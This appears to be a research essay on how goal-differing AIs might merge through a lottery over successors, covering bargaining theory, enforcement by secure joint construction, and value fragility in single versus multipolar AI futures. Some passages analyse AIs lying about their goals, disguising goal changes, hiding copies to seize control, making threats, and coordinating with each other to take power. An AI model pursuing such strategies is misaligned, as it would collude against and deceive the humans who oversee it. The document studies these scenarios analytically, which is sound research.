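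Suppose Alice and Bob own enough to make 100 cakes of either kind, each cares only about the number of their own cakes, and each gets nothing if the talks fail. The Nash bargaining solution gives them 50 each. Equal weights make that division optimal, but tied with every other. Then Alice's kind of cake becomes half as expensive, so they could make 200 of hers or 100 of his. The Nash solution now gives her 100 and him 50, which is optimal only if Bob's cakes count double. A successor with the old equal weights would make 200 cakes for Alice and none for Bob. A fair coin flip between the two original goals gives Alice 100 cakes on average and Bob 50, matching the new Nash solution without any new weights.

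Nisan replied that an agent can choose one policy today for every situation it might face. There is then only one set of options, so one set of weights is enough. This is correct if the parties know how likely each situation is and can commit themselves, but the weights then depend on their beliefs as well as their values. Dai also wondered why anyone would work out a fair bargain, calculate the weights that justify it, and then build a maximizer to find the same answer. The two eventually traced part of their dispute to an ambiguity, since a policy can maximize a function even if the agent that follows it never calculates an expected value.

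### The couple who might move to California

Others accept that the pair breaks the independence axiom and blame the axiom. *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* (Scott Garrabrant, 2022) describes a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job offer in California, and they will move there if he gets it. He would like that far better than either city, and Alice likes California about as much as Boston. Since Bob will probably do so well, they decide to move to Atlanta if the offer doesn't come.

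Adding the same 80% chance of California to both options has reversed the couple's ranking of Boston and Atlanta, which the independence axiom forbids. Garrabrant's alternative is to work out each person's expected utility for a whole plan and rank plans by the geometric average across people. For two people with equal weight, this is the same as ranking by the product. With invented utilities, the reversal looks like this:

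| Plan | Alice | Bob | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.040 |
| Boston | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.080 |
| California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.24 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.197 |
| California, otherwise Boston | 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.08 | 0.176 |

Boston has the higher sum both times. The product is higher for Boston when it is the only alternative to Atlanta, but higher for Atlanta when California is likely. For paperclips and staples, the product is 0 if either result is certain and highest if the coin is exactly fair, so an agent that used the product would insist on the toss.

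The standard argument for independence is that people who violate it will lose money. Someone could let the couple choose the Atlanta plan, wait until the job falls through, and then offer them Boston for a penny. If they pay, they have bought something they could have had for free. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse. They chose Atlanta as part of a plan that gave Bob a good chance of something better, and they stick to the plan even after he loses that chance. Decision theorists on these forums call this *updateless*. Garrabrant also suggests that the couple might act this way even if they had never discussed the plan, because they would have agreed to it.

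One reply in the comments is that the couple's preferences are consistent once the description of each outcome includes what happened to the job. "Atlanta after Bob lost his chance of California" is then a different outcome from plain "Atlanta", and the couple can value it differently. Similarly, an AI could value paperclips more if they resulted from a fair toss. Its preferences would then satisfy the axiom, but it would care about tosses for their own sake, which neither original AI does. Suppose it could either toss a coin that gives each side a 45% chance or rely on an unpredictable shortage of one metal that would give each side 46%. Both sides prefer the shortage, but the AI would choose the toss if it valued tosses enough. The post on Harsanyi's theorem describes this danger for any extra term that rewards equality.

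A second commenter proposed insurance in which, if the job falls through, the couple moves to Boston and Bob more than makes up Alice's loss. With the figures above, compensation that lowers Bob's expected utility by 0.05 and raises Alice's by the same amount would leave her with 0.25 and him with 0.83, so both would do better than under the Atlanta plan. Garrabrant agreed that people who can transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximize the sum. He had chosen a large decision as his example because compensation is often impossible for such decisions, as it is for an AI that wants only staples and can't have enough of them.

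The same commenter also objected to the word "preference". The commenter granted that a couple may have good practical reasons to follow a fair but inefficient rule, but called it a decision rule, since by Harsanyi's theorem only a weighted sum deserves to be called the group's preferences. Garrabrant, who thinks one person's conflicting desires may need the same treatment, asked whether Bob can have preferences if the couple cannot. This dispute is also about a name, because the couple moves to Atlanta whatever anyone calls its reasons. Under the insurance proposal, they would move to Boston instead.

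When AIs merge, the choice between Garrabrant's rule and an ordinary maximizer doesn't affect the toss, but it can matter a lot later. Suppose Alice wins a fair draw, and the successor then discovers a compromise, not considered before, that is worth 0.7 to each side. A successor with only Alice's goal ignores the compromise, but one that ranks whole policies by the product of the two sides' expected utilities adopts it, because the compromise scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and a draw between the two ideal worlds scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

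### Ngo's coalitions

Unforeseen options are also central to Ngo's case against modelling a coalition as a single maximizer. He argues that once Alice and Bob have merged, nothing in the merged agent respects their interests separately. They might want it to value fairness between them, but they can't make it do so if they can choose only a weighted average of their utilities or a lottery over such averages. Since in practice no party can consider every possibility in advance, this makes merging very risky.

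Ngo first described a coin toss between two maximizers as the best they could do, but said it was inflexible because it gives one side priority indefinitely. In an exchange with a commenter, he added that Harsanyi's theorem calls for one weighted average, not a lottery over several. He also rewrote the passage to say that a pair who toss a coin are not acting as a maximizer, since a maximizer can't prefer a mixture of two options to both of them. Slepnev replied that a merger that reaches the frontier always produces a maximizer, even if a coin toss determines which one. They don't really disagree here, because Ngo is describing the pair and Slepnev is describing the successor.

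They do disagree about what competent AIs will build. Ngo's alternative, *coalitional agency*, is a group whose members keep their own goals and agree on a procedure in which honesty is each member's best strategy. The simplest example is dividing a cake by letting one person cut and the other choose. For larger coalitions, he suggests prediction markets to combine beliefs, auctions to select plans, and votes to settle values. The voting system he cites, from Newberry and Ord's work on moral uncertainty, gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the vote.

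Ngo's coalition may draw lots too, but it can draw again when a new question comes up, and a member who loses one draw still has a vote in the next. However, separate draws miss the gains from trading one decision against another, unless the members bargain before they vote. Ngo calls the theory vague and tentative, and concedes that bargaining may produce a procedure that nobody could describe as having beliefs or goals. An outsider could still tell such a coalition from a successor chosen by lot, because the coalition would sometimes help its weaker members even when this left the stronger ones worse off, while a successor with only the winner's goal would never do that for the loser.

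## Setting the odds and holding the loser to the result

A successor with only the winner's goal does nothing for the loser, so each party gets only a chance of winning in return for its resources. The parties therefore have to agree on the odds, and each has to believe that the other will accept the result.

### The range of acceptable odds

An agent that is free to refuse a merger will refuse any deal worth less to it than fighting. This is the *participation condition*. In the version of the paperclip example Dai used on LessWrong, each AI needs 90% of the universe and has a 30% chance of winning it in a war. There is a 40% chance that war leaves both with nothing.

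Let p be the chance that the draw gives control to the paperclip AI, and suppose the winner is sure to reach its goal. The paperclip AI accepts if p is at least 0.3, and the staple AI accepts if 1 − p is at least 0.3. Both therefore accept any p from 0.3 to 0.7.

The range of acceptable odds is 40 points wide because 40% of wars would end with neither AI winning. If the first AI would win a war with probability a and the second with probability b, the acceptable odds of control for the first run from a to 1 − b. Whenever a war might ruin both AIs, some lottery is better for both than fighting. The range narrows if the successor might fail. If the successor has a 90% chance of success, each AI would need at least a one-third chance of control to match its 30% chance of winning a war.

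States face the same problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, supposes that fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, so a state that wins with probability p expects p(1 − d). With even chances and d = 0.4, that is 0.3 again. The political scientist James Fearon had argued that states might fight because they can't divide what they are fighting over. Powell replies that because fighting destroys part of the prize, there is always some agreement that both states would prefer to war. Even if the prize is indivisible, they could draw lots with the same odds as the war. They fail to reach such an agreement because neither can commit itself to respecting it.

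Dai proposed the participation condition for an AI that would act for all of humanity, and a commenter objected that it would protect a kidnapper, who loses something when the captive goes free. Dai answered that the builders can't entirely choose whom to make worse off, because anyone with the power to shut the project down needs a reason not to. The condition thus protects parties that can cause trouble, while a party with no chance of winning a war would accept any odds above zero.

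### Power and threats

The participation condition leaves the two AIs 40 points to bargain over. If they use the Nash bargaining solution, they split the gain from avoiding war equally, and the paperclip AI's chance in the draw is

p = (1 + a − b) / 2.

So each percentage point the paperclip AI adds to its own chance of winning a war raises its chance of winning the draw by half a point, and so does each point it takes from the staple AI's chance of winning the war. The table gives invented examples.

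| Paperclip AI's preparations | Its chance in a war | Staple AI's chance in a war | Acceptable odds for paperclips | Odds with equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30–70% | 50% |
| A larger army | 50% | 20% | 50–80% | 65% |
| A weapon that only hurts the staple AI's chances | 30% | 10% | 30–90% | 60% |
| A weapon that hurts both, but staples more | 25% | 5% | 25–95% | 60% |

With the last weapon, the paperclip AI has made war worse for itself and still gains ten points in the draw, without ever using the weapon. Both AIs therefore have a reason to arm before they negotiate, and whatever they spend on arms comes out of the resources they are bargaining over. (Whether odds set by power could be fair is a separate question.)

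An AI can also gain by committing in advance to refuse worse terms. Suppose the paperclip AI rebuilds itself to refuse any draw that gives it less than a 69% chance of winning, and proves this to the staple AI. The staple AI must then choose between a 31% chance in the draw and a 30% chance in a war. A forum commenter described this advantage of committing first, and another replied that it works only against an opponent that treats the commitment as fixed and chooses its best response to it. An AI known to refuse such offers would give its rivals less reason to make them.

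The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent cooperation failures between powerful AIs, warns that credible commitments could let several parties lock in incompatible demands. If both AIs committed to demanding 69% at the same moment, their demands would total 138%, and they would end up in the war that both wanted to avoid.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

So far both AIs have agreed about how a war would go. If each thought it would win 70% of the time, the paperclip AI would insist on at least a 70% chance of winning the lottery and the staple AI would allow it at most 30%, so they could not agree on any odds. Uncertainty can also lead to war in a less extreme case. Powell explains that a state unsure of its rival's strength can make a generous offer or risk a refusal, and its best offer usually carries some risk of war. Slepnev has suggested that AIs might fight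 less than humans do if they are better at establishing common knowledge of who would win.

The parties may also disagree about facts that affect what the successor should do. In Dai's example of the locked safe, each AI is 90% sure of a different combination and expects 2.7 utils from trying it. A successor with averaged beliefs would leave the safe shut, so the AIs refuse to merge.

Averaging the beliefs is unnecessary. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two players who build a machine to act for them. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch proved that the machine's policy is Pareto optimal, by the players' own expectations, only if the machine follows two rules. It must judge how well a plan serves each player by that player's own beliefs. It must also change the players' weights as it learns, multiplying each weight by the probability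 that the player had given to what the machine has since observed:

Alice's priority : Bob's priority = w₁ · P₁(observations) : w₂ · P₂(observations).

Suppose that the contents of the safe go to whichever AI supplied the combination. A successor that follows Critch's rules values each AI's guess at 2.7 utils for that AI. It tries both, so neither AI loses anything by merging. The first AI gave its own combination a 90% probability of working, and the second AI gave it at most 10%. If that combination works, a successor that started with equal weights would then give the first AI's interests at least nine times the weight of the second's.

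Critch points out that the players would choose this seemingly harsh penalty for a wrong guess about a safe, because it works like a bet that each expects to win. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They can agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from an even split. A robot that maximized a sum of their utilities with fixed weights could not carry out this agreement.

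The bet is a lottery over who gets the whole cake, decided by the cake's color instead of a coin. If we rescale the utilities so that a whole cake is worth 1, an even split gives each player 0.67, for a total of 1.33, while a fair coin gives each an expected 0.5, for a total of 1. The bet gives each player an expected 0.9 by their own beliefs, for a total of 1.8. Disagreement about the facts can therefore lead parties to gamble for control when they would otherwise have compromised.

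Critch's theorem does not determine the initial weights. Even a machine that served only Alice would be Pareto optimal, so the players still have to bargain over the weights, and what each could get without a deal matters as much as before.

### When both sides expect to win

Two AIs can both prefer a lottery to a compromise because at least one of them overestimates its chance of winning. Suppose the compromise is worth 0.6 to each AI, while controlling the successor is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If next year's metal prices decide which AI gets control, and each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, both expect 0.7 from the lottery and prefer it to the compromise. But their true chances add up to 100%, so at least one has a chance of 50% or less and would be better off with the compromise.

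The social choice theorist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate it with two gentlemen who agree to a duel. For each man, winning is worth 1, not fighting is worth 0 and dying is worth −5, so he gains from the duel only if his chance of winning is above five-sixths, or about 83%. Both want to fight because each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Gilboa and his co-authors argue that their agreement gives society no reason to approve of the duel. They would require society to follow unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. Qu cites several economists who think society may be better off if it restricts trades that depend on disagreements about probabilities.

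A coin that both AIs consider fair meets this requirement, but the draw based on metal prices does not. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that can also approve some deals between parties with different beliefs. Everyone must prefer the deal, and everyone must still gain under at least one belief that they could all share. If the alternative is a war that each AI has a 30% chance of winning, the metal-price draw passes, because both would still prefer it if they thought the odds were even. If the alternative is the compromise worth 0.6 to each, the draw fails. Critch's cake bet also fails when the alternative is an even split. Under any shared belief, the bet is worth 30 to the two players together and the split is worth 40, so at least one of them would do better with the split.

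People can also agree on the odds and still be mistaken. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, describe three possible states of the world with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. One person learns that the third state is false, and another learns that the first is false. Their combined evidence shows that the second state is true. But each alone is 96% sure that it is false, so both favor a plan that pays off only in the other two states, and they agree on its chance of success. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) adds that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the 2004 rule would already know enough to combine their evidence.

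AIs about to merge should therefore share their evidence before they set the odds. Critch suggests that a party might give up some control over the shared machine in exchange for what the other party knows.

AIs could still bet on a disputed event. If each maximizes expected utility by its own beliefs, Critch's theorem describes the deals they cannot improve. The economists object to an outsider treating the AIs' consent as proof that the deal is good for both.

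### Carrying out the draw

The best-known proposal for enforcing a merger began as a way for one AI to prove to another what program it runs. Tim Freeman suggested that both AIs could watch a new machine being built to run the agreed program, after which the first AI would give the machine all its resources and shut down. Dai noticed that the two AIs could merge this way if the second also handed over its resources and shut down, and named the technique *secure joint construction*.

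Without such a rebuilding, an observer has to infer what code a machine is running from evidence such as a copy of its memory, as a commenter says in an answer to the forum question *How could AIs see each other's source code*.

Parties could put the pieces together in five steps:

1. **Agree on the odds.** Suppose the paperclip AI is to have a 65% chance.
2. **Produce a random number.** Each AI secretly picks a whole number from 0 to 99. They will add the two and keep the last two digits, and paperclips win if the result is below 65. If either AI picks at random, every result is equally likely, whatever the other AI does. Neither may see the other's number before choosing, so each first hands over its number in an encrypted form that it can't later change.
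3. **Build the successor.** Both AIs inspect it during construction. Its program contains both goals and the rule for choosing between them. Critch's model also lets the machine make a random choice at the start, which it never reconsiders.
4. **Transfer the resources.** Neither AI wants to go first and risk giving everything away. Dai's solution is to program the successor so that if only one AI transfers its resources, the successor acts exactly as that AI would have acted.
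5. **Shut down the originals.** Only then does the successor decrypt the two numbers and learn which goal it will pursue.

The result has to stay secret until the last step. Dai gave an example of what could otherwise go wrong. Country A has a 90% chance of conquering country B in a war that would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead. If nothing holds A to the result, it will attack anyway when it loses the roll, and will win nine times out of ten. Rolling the die would then raise B's risk of conquest from 90% to 99%.

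Ngo made the same objection to a coin toss between two merging agents, since the loser gains nothing by keeping its promise. With the five steps, the loser gives up its army before it learns the result, and neither AI can work out the result in advance and back out, as long as the encryption holds.

Secure joint construction would make threats enforceable as well as promises. A player's *security level* is the best result it can guarantee itself, whatever the other player does. Slepnev and another forum commenter worked out that if the joint machine can use random draws, two players can enforce any deal that gives each of them at least its security level, because they can program the machine to punish a player who refuses to join. Suppose the staple AI could hold the paperclip AI to a 10% chance of winning by fighting only to hurt it, however much it hurt itself. Threatening to do so could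 then get the paperclip AI to accept a draw that gave it only a 10% chance, well below the 30% it would have in an ordinary war.

The technique also depends on each side handing over everything. One commenter objected that the AIs would need to trust everyone who still owed allegiance to either of them, and that distance might make the inspection impractical. Dai acknowledged assuming that the necessary technology would exist. Another commenter thought that AIs might find it easier than humans to break agreements, because a program can copy itself anywhere in the world.

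A hidden copy need not ruin the deal, however. Suppose the draw is even, and the staple AI has hidden a copy that might seize control from the successor if staples lose. The honest paperclip AI still does better than in a war as long as the copy's chance of success is below 40%, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is the paperclip AI's chance of winning a war. If the draw gave the paperclip AI only a 35% chance, that limit would fall to about 14%. Odds near the edge of the acceptable range therefore need much stricter enforcement.

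### Neural networks and false claims

Dai raised secure joint construction in the discussion of Ngo's 2025 proposal. Ngo answered that it works only with an explicit utility function, because the parties could watch an uninterpretable neural network being built and still not know its goals. In an earlier discussion, Dai had suggested that AIs might isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals and build a successor that optimizes a weighted average of those parts' outputs. Dai also thought that AIs whose goals were easy to isolate might outcompete the others because they could merge more easily.

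Ngo's objection is stronger against a compromise function than against a lottery. To build a compromise function, the AIs have to find their goals before they can combine them. In a lottery, the successor can run a copy of the winner's network. The paperclip AI can check that the successor contains an exact copy of its own network without understanding how that network works. It doesn't need to understand the staple AI's network either, unless that network might do something worse than leave it with nothing. Both AIs need to understand the program that makes the draw and make sure that neither network runs until the draw is over.

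Ngo's other objection was that parties could lie about what they want. An AI might demand more cake by claiming that it gets very angry without it. Even if this was false at first, the AI could use secure joint construction to become one that does get angry, and so "prove" its claim.

Once the odds are fixed, the parties have no reason to lie about their goals, but they can still lie beforehand to get better odds. Critch notes that a player may exaggerate how well it would do without a deal. An AI could also rebuild itself to mind war less, as in Ngo's example. In the war with a 40% chance of mutual ruin, an AI that got half a util from ruin would value fighting at 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, and would refuse any lottery that gave it less than an even chance.

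Dai replied that the parties should agree on some way to find out what each AI originally wanted, perhaps from records of its training, rather than rely on what it reports or even on its present utility function. He added that a superintelligent AI would probably have a good idea of the other's goals anyway. Ngo doubted this, because an AI's ability to deceive would grow along with its rival's ability to detect deception. He also thought the records might not show whether an AI had sincerely changed its goals or had only become better at disguising them.

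Dai then suggested that AIs might develop a way to reveal their internals to each other, provided both did so. The precedent was the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies alone. If a flock of geese set off a warning radar, a spy could report that no attack was under way.

Such inspections would help most with claims about military strength, because weapons and factories are easier to check than goals. If an AI claimed not to mind ruin, the other side would have to read its goals to test the claim, and Ngo's doubts about neural networks would then apply to the lottery too.

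## How a balance of power might soften mistakes in values

After a lottery for control, how good the world is for everyone else depends on the winner's values. If those values are slightly wrong, a world in which many agents share power might be better than a world run by any one of them. Whether it is better depends on whose values are used to judge it. We call that person the *evaluator*, who need not be one of the agents in power.

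### Value fragility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligent AI, argued that the future would contain almost nothing of worth unless a detailed copy of human values shaped it. If the copy left out boredom, the future might consist of one excellent experience repeated forever. If it left out the desire for contact with reality, everyone might live in a machine that supplies pleasant illusions. If it left out the value of consciousness, the future would contain no one able to experience it.

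The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) generalizes this worry to any two agents in *Value fragility and AI takeover*. He defines *value fragility* as the claim that if the values two agents would endorse after careful reflection differ slightly, a future optimized very intensely for one agent's values will by default be worth little by the other's.

The usual argument for the claim is called *extremal Goodhart*. Suppose an AI promotes smiles and the evaluator cares about happiness. Among ordinary ways of running a town, those that produce more smiles mostly produce more happiness too. But an AI that can choose among all possible arrangements of matter will find some with far more smiles than any town, such as trillions of tiny plastic faces, where more smiles no longer mean more happiness. The evaluator would then value the AI's favorite world about as much as a world picked at random.

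Carlsmith doesn't think this proves that values must be exactly right, and he gives several exceptions. An agent that wants at least one paperclip will be happy with the world of an agent that wants as many as possible. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering may not mind a universe of paperclips. An agent that cares even a little about what others want can easily satisfy those with modest wishes. Carlsmith also suspects that the paperclip example makes value fragility look more plausible than it is, because wanting paperclips is far more than a slight departure from human values. It is harder to judge the case of an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean.

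### Why the argument applies to humans too

Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, points out that the Goodhart argument isn't limited to AIs. Some of his friends would be content with a future of ideal experiences inside machines, which would be a disaster by Yudkowsky's standards. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each fill the universe with something the other considers nearly worthless. Moral systems agree about everyday cases such as theft and charity partly because people designed them to fit those cases, but they can recommend very different things once someone has the power to take them to extremes.

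Humans might come to agree if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defense. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives a reason to doubt it. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so people's views may be close now only because they have not had time to diverge, just as people who set out from the same spot in different directions are close together after 10 meters but not after 100 miles.

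Taken to its limit, this reasoning would lead each of us to trust nobody else with the future, not even our own later selves. Carlsmith doesn't go that far, and he expects that many humans would create a much better future than one full of paperclips. He concludes that the trouble comes largely from imagining any agent as dictator of the universe. People have never had identical values, and they have relied on checks and balances partly so that they never have to find out what their neighbors would do with unlimited power.

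### Many agents, none of them with the right values

Dividing power helps the evaluator only if the combined result is better than what a single agent would produce. Carlsmith imagines an evaluator and many other agents, all of whose values differ at least slightly from the evaluator's. *Multipolar value fragility* is the claim that a future intensely optimized by all these agents together will by default be worth very little to the evaluator. In this case, no one with exactly the evaluator's values has any power.

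One argument for the claim is that if the agents combine their utility functions to capture the gains from trade, as Dai expected AIs to do, they would act like one agent with a compromise function. That function would still differ from the evaluator's, so ordinary value fragility would apply to it. Carlsmith answers that this prediction about real agents needs its own evidence.

The agents might instead divide up the universe and each optimize its own part. Carlsmith imagines one agent making paperclips, another staples and another thumbtacks. An evaluator who sees no value in office supplies gains nothing from the variety. He again questions whether the agents would divide things up this way.

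Many people nevertheless feel that a future with several powers is safer. Carlsmith shares some of this intuition but says he doesn't yet see a very strong argument for it, and he invites readers to spell one out. His own suggestions, the replies to them and later work contain five reasons why many value holders might do less damage than one.

### Someone with good values may hold a share

When more agents have power, it is more likely that one of them shares the evaluator's values. Carlsmith replies that this doesn't count against multipolar value fragility, because that claim is about cases where nobody in power has the evaluator's values. He also thinks adding agents may not help much in practice. If good values are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, poor attempts to instill them will rarely succeed, even across many agents.

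In a reply to Carlsmith, Matthew Barnett considers a case where the evaluator holds a share of power directly. A selfish person lives among billions of people who don't share his goals and could easily take everything he owns. They mostly leave him alone because of laws, moral norms and respect for other people. Barnett hopes that misaligned AIs would treat humans the same way. His example shows that a weak party can do well without controlling the world, as long as the strong keep respecting it.

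Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* puts numbers on the dart-throwing. In its simplest model, most powerholders are "easygoers" who want a pleasant life in our own galaxy and care little about the rest. A few are "bodhisattvas", who would use vast resources for what is truly best, and a few are "rivals", who want the same resources for something incompatible. The easygoers leave the distant galaxies cheap, so the bodhisattvas and rivals divide them. If a fraction p of people are bodhisattvas and a fraction q are rivals, then with N powerholders the bodhisattvas get, on average, this share of the distant resources:

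p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

The part in square brackets is the chance that the group contains at least one bodhisattva or rival. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, the results are:

| Powerholders | Average share going to bodhisattvas |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

Beyond that point, adding people makes the result more predictable but no better on average. The model works as a reply to Carlsmith only if good values are rare rather than practically nonexistent. Forethought's rough estimates of how common bodhisattvas are range from one person in four to one in a million, and it warns that people who seized power together would probably be more alike than people chosen at random.

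A group with a small share of power can still get most of what it wants if it trades with the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a comfortable utopia in the Milky Way, while a few utilitarians want to create as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy, both groups get nearly everything they want. If only a narrow range of futures would be very good, they consider this kind of trade the most likely way to reach one. They expect much smaller gains from trade between groups that always want more resources, because each unit one group uses is a real loss to the other.

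### Errors may cancel out

Agents whose values are all wrong may be wrong in different directions. Suppose the evaluator thinks a good life needs equal amounts of pleasure and knowledge, and scores a life at 2√(xy), where x and y are the fractions of its resources that go to each. A perfect life scores 1. One agent would put 90% into pleasure and another would put 90% into knowledge, so a life designed by either scores 0.6. If each agent's utility is a weighted sum of the logarithms of x and y, a successor that gives the two agents equal weight will choose equal amounts and score 1. The successor acts as a single agent, but its values are better than those of either original agent.

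Splitting the universe between the agents would not soften mistakes in their values. Each agent would design the lives in its own half, and every life would still score 0.6.

For averaging to help, the errors also have to be independent. If two agents both want too much pleasure, say 90% and 80%, a successor that averages them wants 85% and scores 0.71, about halfway between their separate scores of 0.6 and 0.8. AIs with similar training could easily make the same mistakes, and if all of them ignore knowledge, a successor that averages their values will ignore it too. Averaging also doesn't help if one agent wants paperclips and the other wants staples, because their errors don't cancel out to anything the evaluator wants.

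Even in favorable cases, averaging reduces errors but does not remove them. With 100 independent agents, the typical error in a weight shrinks to a tenth of its former size. That would not help if any error at all ruined the future. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also replied to Carlsmith, thinks value is only "kind of fragile". If he is right, reducing errors this much could greatly improve the outcome.

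### Between them, the agents may cover more of what matters

One agent may care about something that another overlooks. Whether this helps depends on whether the good things are valuable separately. If the evaluator values forests and symphonies independently, a world where one agent plants forests and another writes symphonies contains both. But Yudkowsky's examples involve ingredients that have to occur together. A future would not be good if one region were full of conscious people repeating the same moment and another were full of varied but unconscious machines.

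Compromise can sometimes combine things that different groups value separately. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. Instead of each creating its own kind of being, they could agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise. An evaluator who wants both would be much better off, even though neither group wanted both at the start.

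Cooperation can also lead agents to act on a concern that they all share but none puts first. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* calls something a *moral public good* if many people want it to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose 1,000 agents each get 1 util from every unit of resources spent on monuments to themselves, and 0.01 utils from every unit that anyone spends on relieving suffering. Acting alone, they all build monuments. If they agree to each spend one unit on relief instead, each loses 1 util and gains 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. In general, such a deal benefits everyone if the number of agents is greater than 1 divided by the value each puts on the shared good relative to its favorite.

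This seems the best answer to Carlsmith's challenge, because no agent has to share the evaluator's values. An evaluator who cares about suffering and despises monuments still gets a good world. But the agents must care a little about the right thing, and Carlsmith warns that agents with complicated values can care about many things without caring about exactly what the evaluator does. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people agree about health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may disappear once technology lets everyone pursue their final goals directly.

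The agents also have to keep the deal, but each would prefer to go on building monuments while the others pay for relief. Forethought therefore warns against splitting the world into millions of independent powers with no way to make anyone contribute, and favors widely shared power under a government that can tax. A successor that maximized the sum of the agents' utilities would fund the relief without taxes.

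### Mutual checks may prevent extremes

If extreme optimization is what ruins the future, rivals might help by limiting it. Carlsmith suggests that the danger might lie in going from 90% to 99.9999% of what an agent could get, and rivals might keep every agent below 90%. But he can't think of a convincing example, and he points out that an agent with rivals still does the best it can with the options it has. For example, a paperclip maker held to 90% of its ambitions would still make only paperclips.

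Checks look more useful if they remove an AI's options than if they only make it less likely to succeed. If the AI that promotes smiles needs other agents' consent before it can replace a town with plastic faces, agents who want people to live long lives or govern themselves will refuse. The AI is then left with ordinary policies, among which more smiles usually means more happiness. Carlsmith makes the related point that agents with similar values act more alike if they search a restricted set of options. But the protection fails if no other agent minds losing the town, or if the AI can get their consent by offering something in return.

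Some historical evidence favors dividing power. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that centralized rule has been associated with totalitarianism, human rights abuses and even genocide, while institutions with several centers of power have proved more resilient. But those institutions divided power among humans, who resemble one another far more than two AIs with unrelated goals might.

Rivals can also make things worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe someone who threatens to mistreat animals unless a person who cares about them hands over resources. If agents carry out even a small fraction of such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good that trade achieves. Forethought adds "destroyers" to its model, people who would wreck everything if they could. Under its guesses about how common destroyers are, adding powerholders improves the expected outcome only until there are about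 10,000. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely, though, that one person could do so much damage alone.

### Agents may correct one another over time

In a world of many AIs, the first one doesn't have to be right, because people can learn from its mistakes when they build the next. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) contrasts this with a single all-powerful AI, which its makers have to get right on the first attempt. Researchers in 2015 had seen nothing like GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, and would almost certainly have failed to align it. A few years of trial and error with earlier systems gave developers methods that worked reasonably well.

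Discussion among equals could improve values too. A dictator may hear only from flatterers and obliging AIs, while people who share power have to listen to those who disagree. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from moving from one powerholder to between 10 and 100. It expects further gains up to about 10,000, because someone with unusual values may notice a kind of good that everyone else has missed.

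Competition may also reward decent behavior. Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, argues that kindness, honesty and anger at cheats evolved because they help groups cooperate, so AIs that deal with one another repeatedly might develop something similar. This requires that the agents have roughly equal power, gain from cooperating, remember who cheated, and can't simply calculate when betrayal would benefit them. Merging would change this situation, and Beren accepts that it might again leave a single agent.

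Carlsmith asks why any of this friction should make the future better by the evaluator's standards in particular. Agents can become excellent partners to one another without caring about anyone who has nothing to offer them. Competition can also work against human values. Beren notes that AIs that spend some resources helping humans may expand more slowly than those that spend everything on expansion, and that random drift in values will usually lead away from human ones.

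The history of moral progress suggests a similar limit on what a balance of power can correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that much of the progress against discrimination and cruelty happened because victims protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do any of this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Future developers might design digital minds that enjoy their servitude and never complain. If that servitude were wrong, a balance of power wouldn't correct it unless someone with power objected on their behalf.

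## What the lottery removes and what it keeps

After a lottery over successors, one party's values control everything. An outside evaluator may then lose the benefits of many value holders, but a split or a successor with a compromise function can lose some of them too. Unless credited to a source, the calculations below are original and use invented figures.

### A share for good values

Suppose ten parties hold equal power. One, the ally, has exactly the evaluator's values, and the other nine would build worlds the evaluator considers worthless. A split gives the ally a tenth of the resources for certain, and a lottery gives it a 10% chance of getting all of them. The table shows the evaluator's expected value from each, where 1 is the most the evaluator could get.

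| How value depends on the ally's resources | Split | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| It grows in proportion to them | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5% of the universe is enough for full value | 1 | 0.1 |
| Anything below 60% is worth nothing | 0 | 0.1 |

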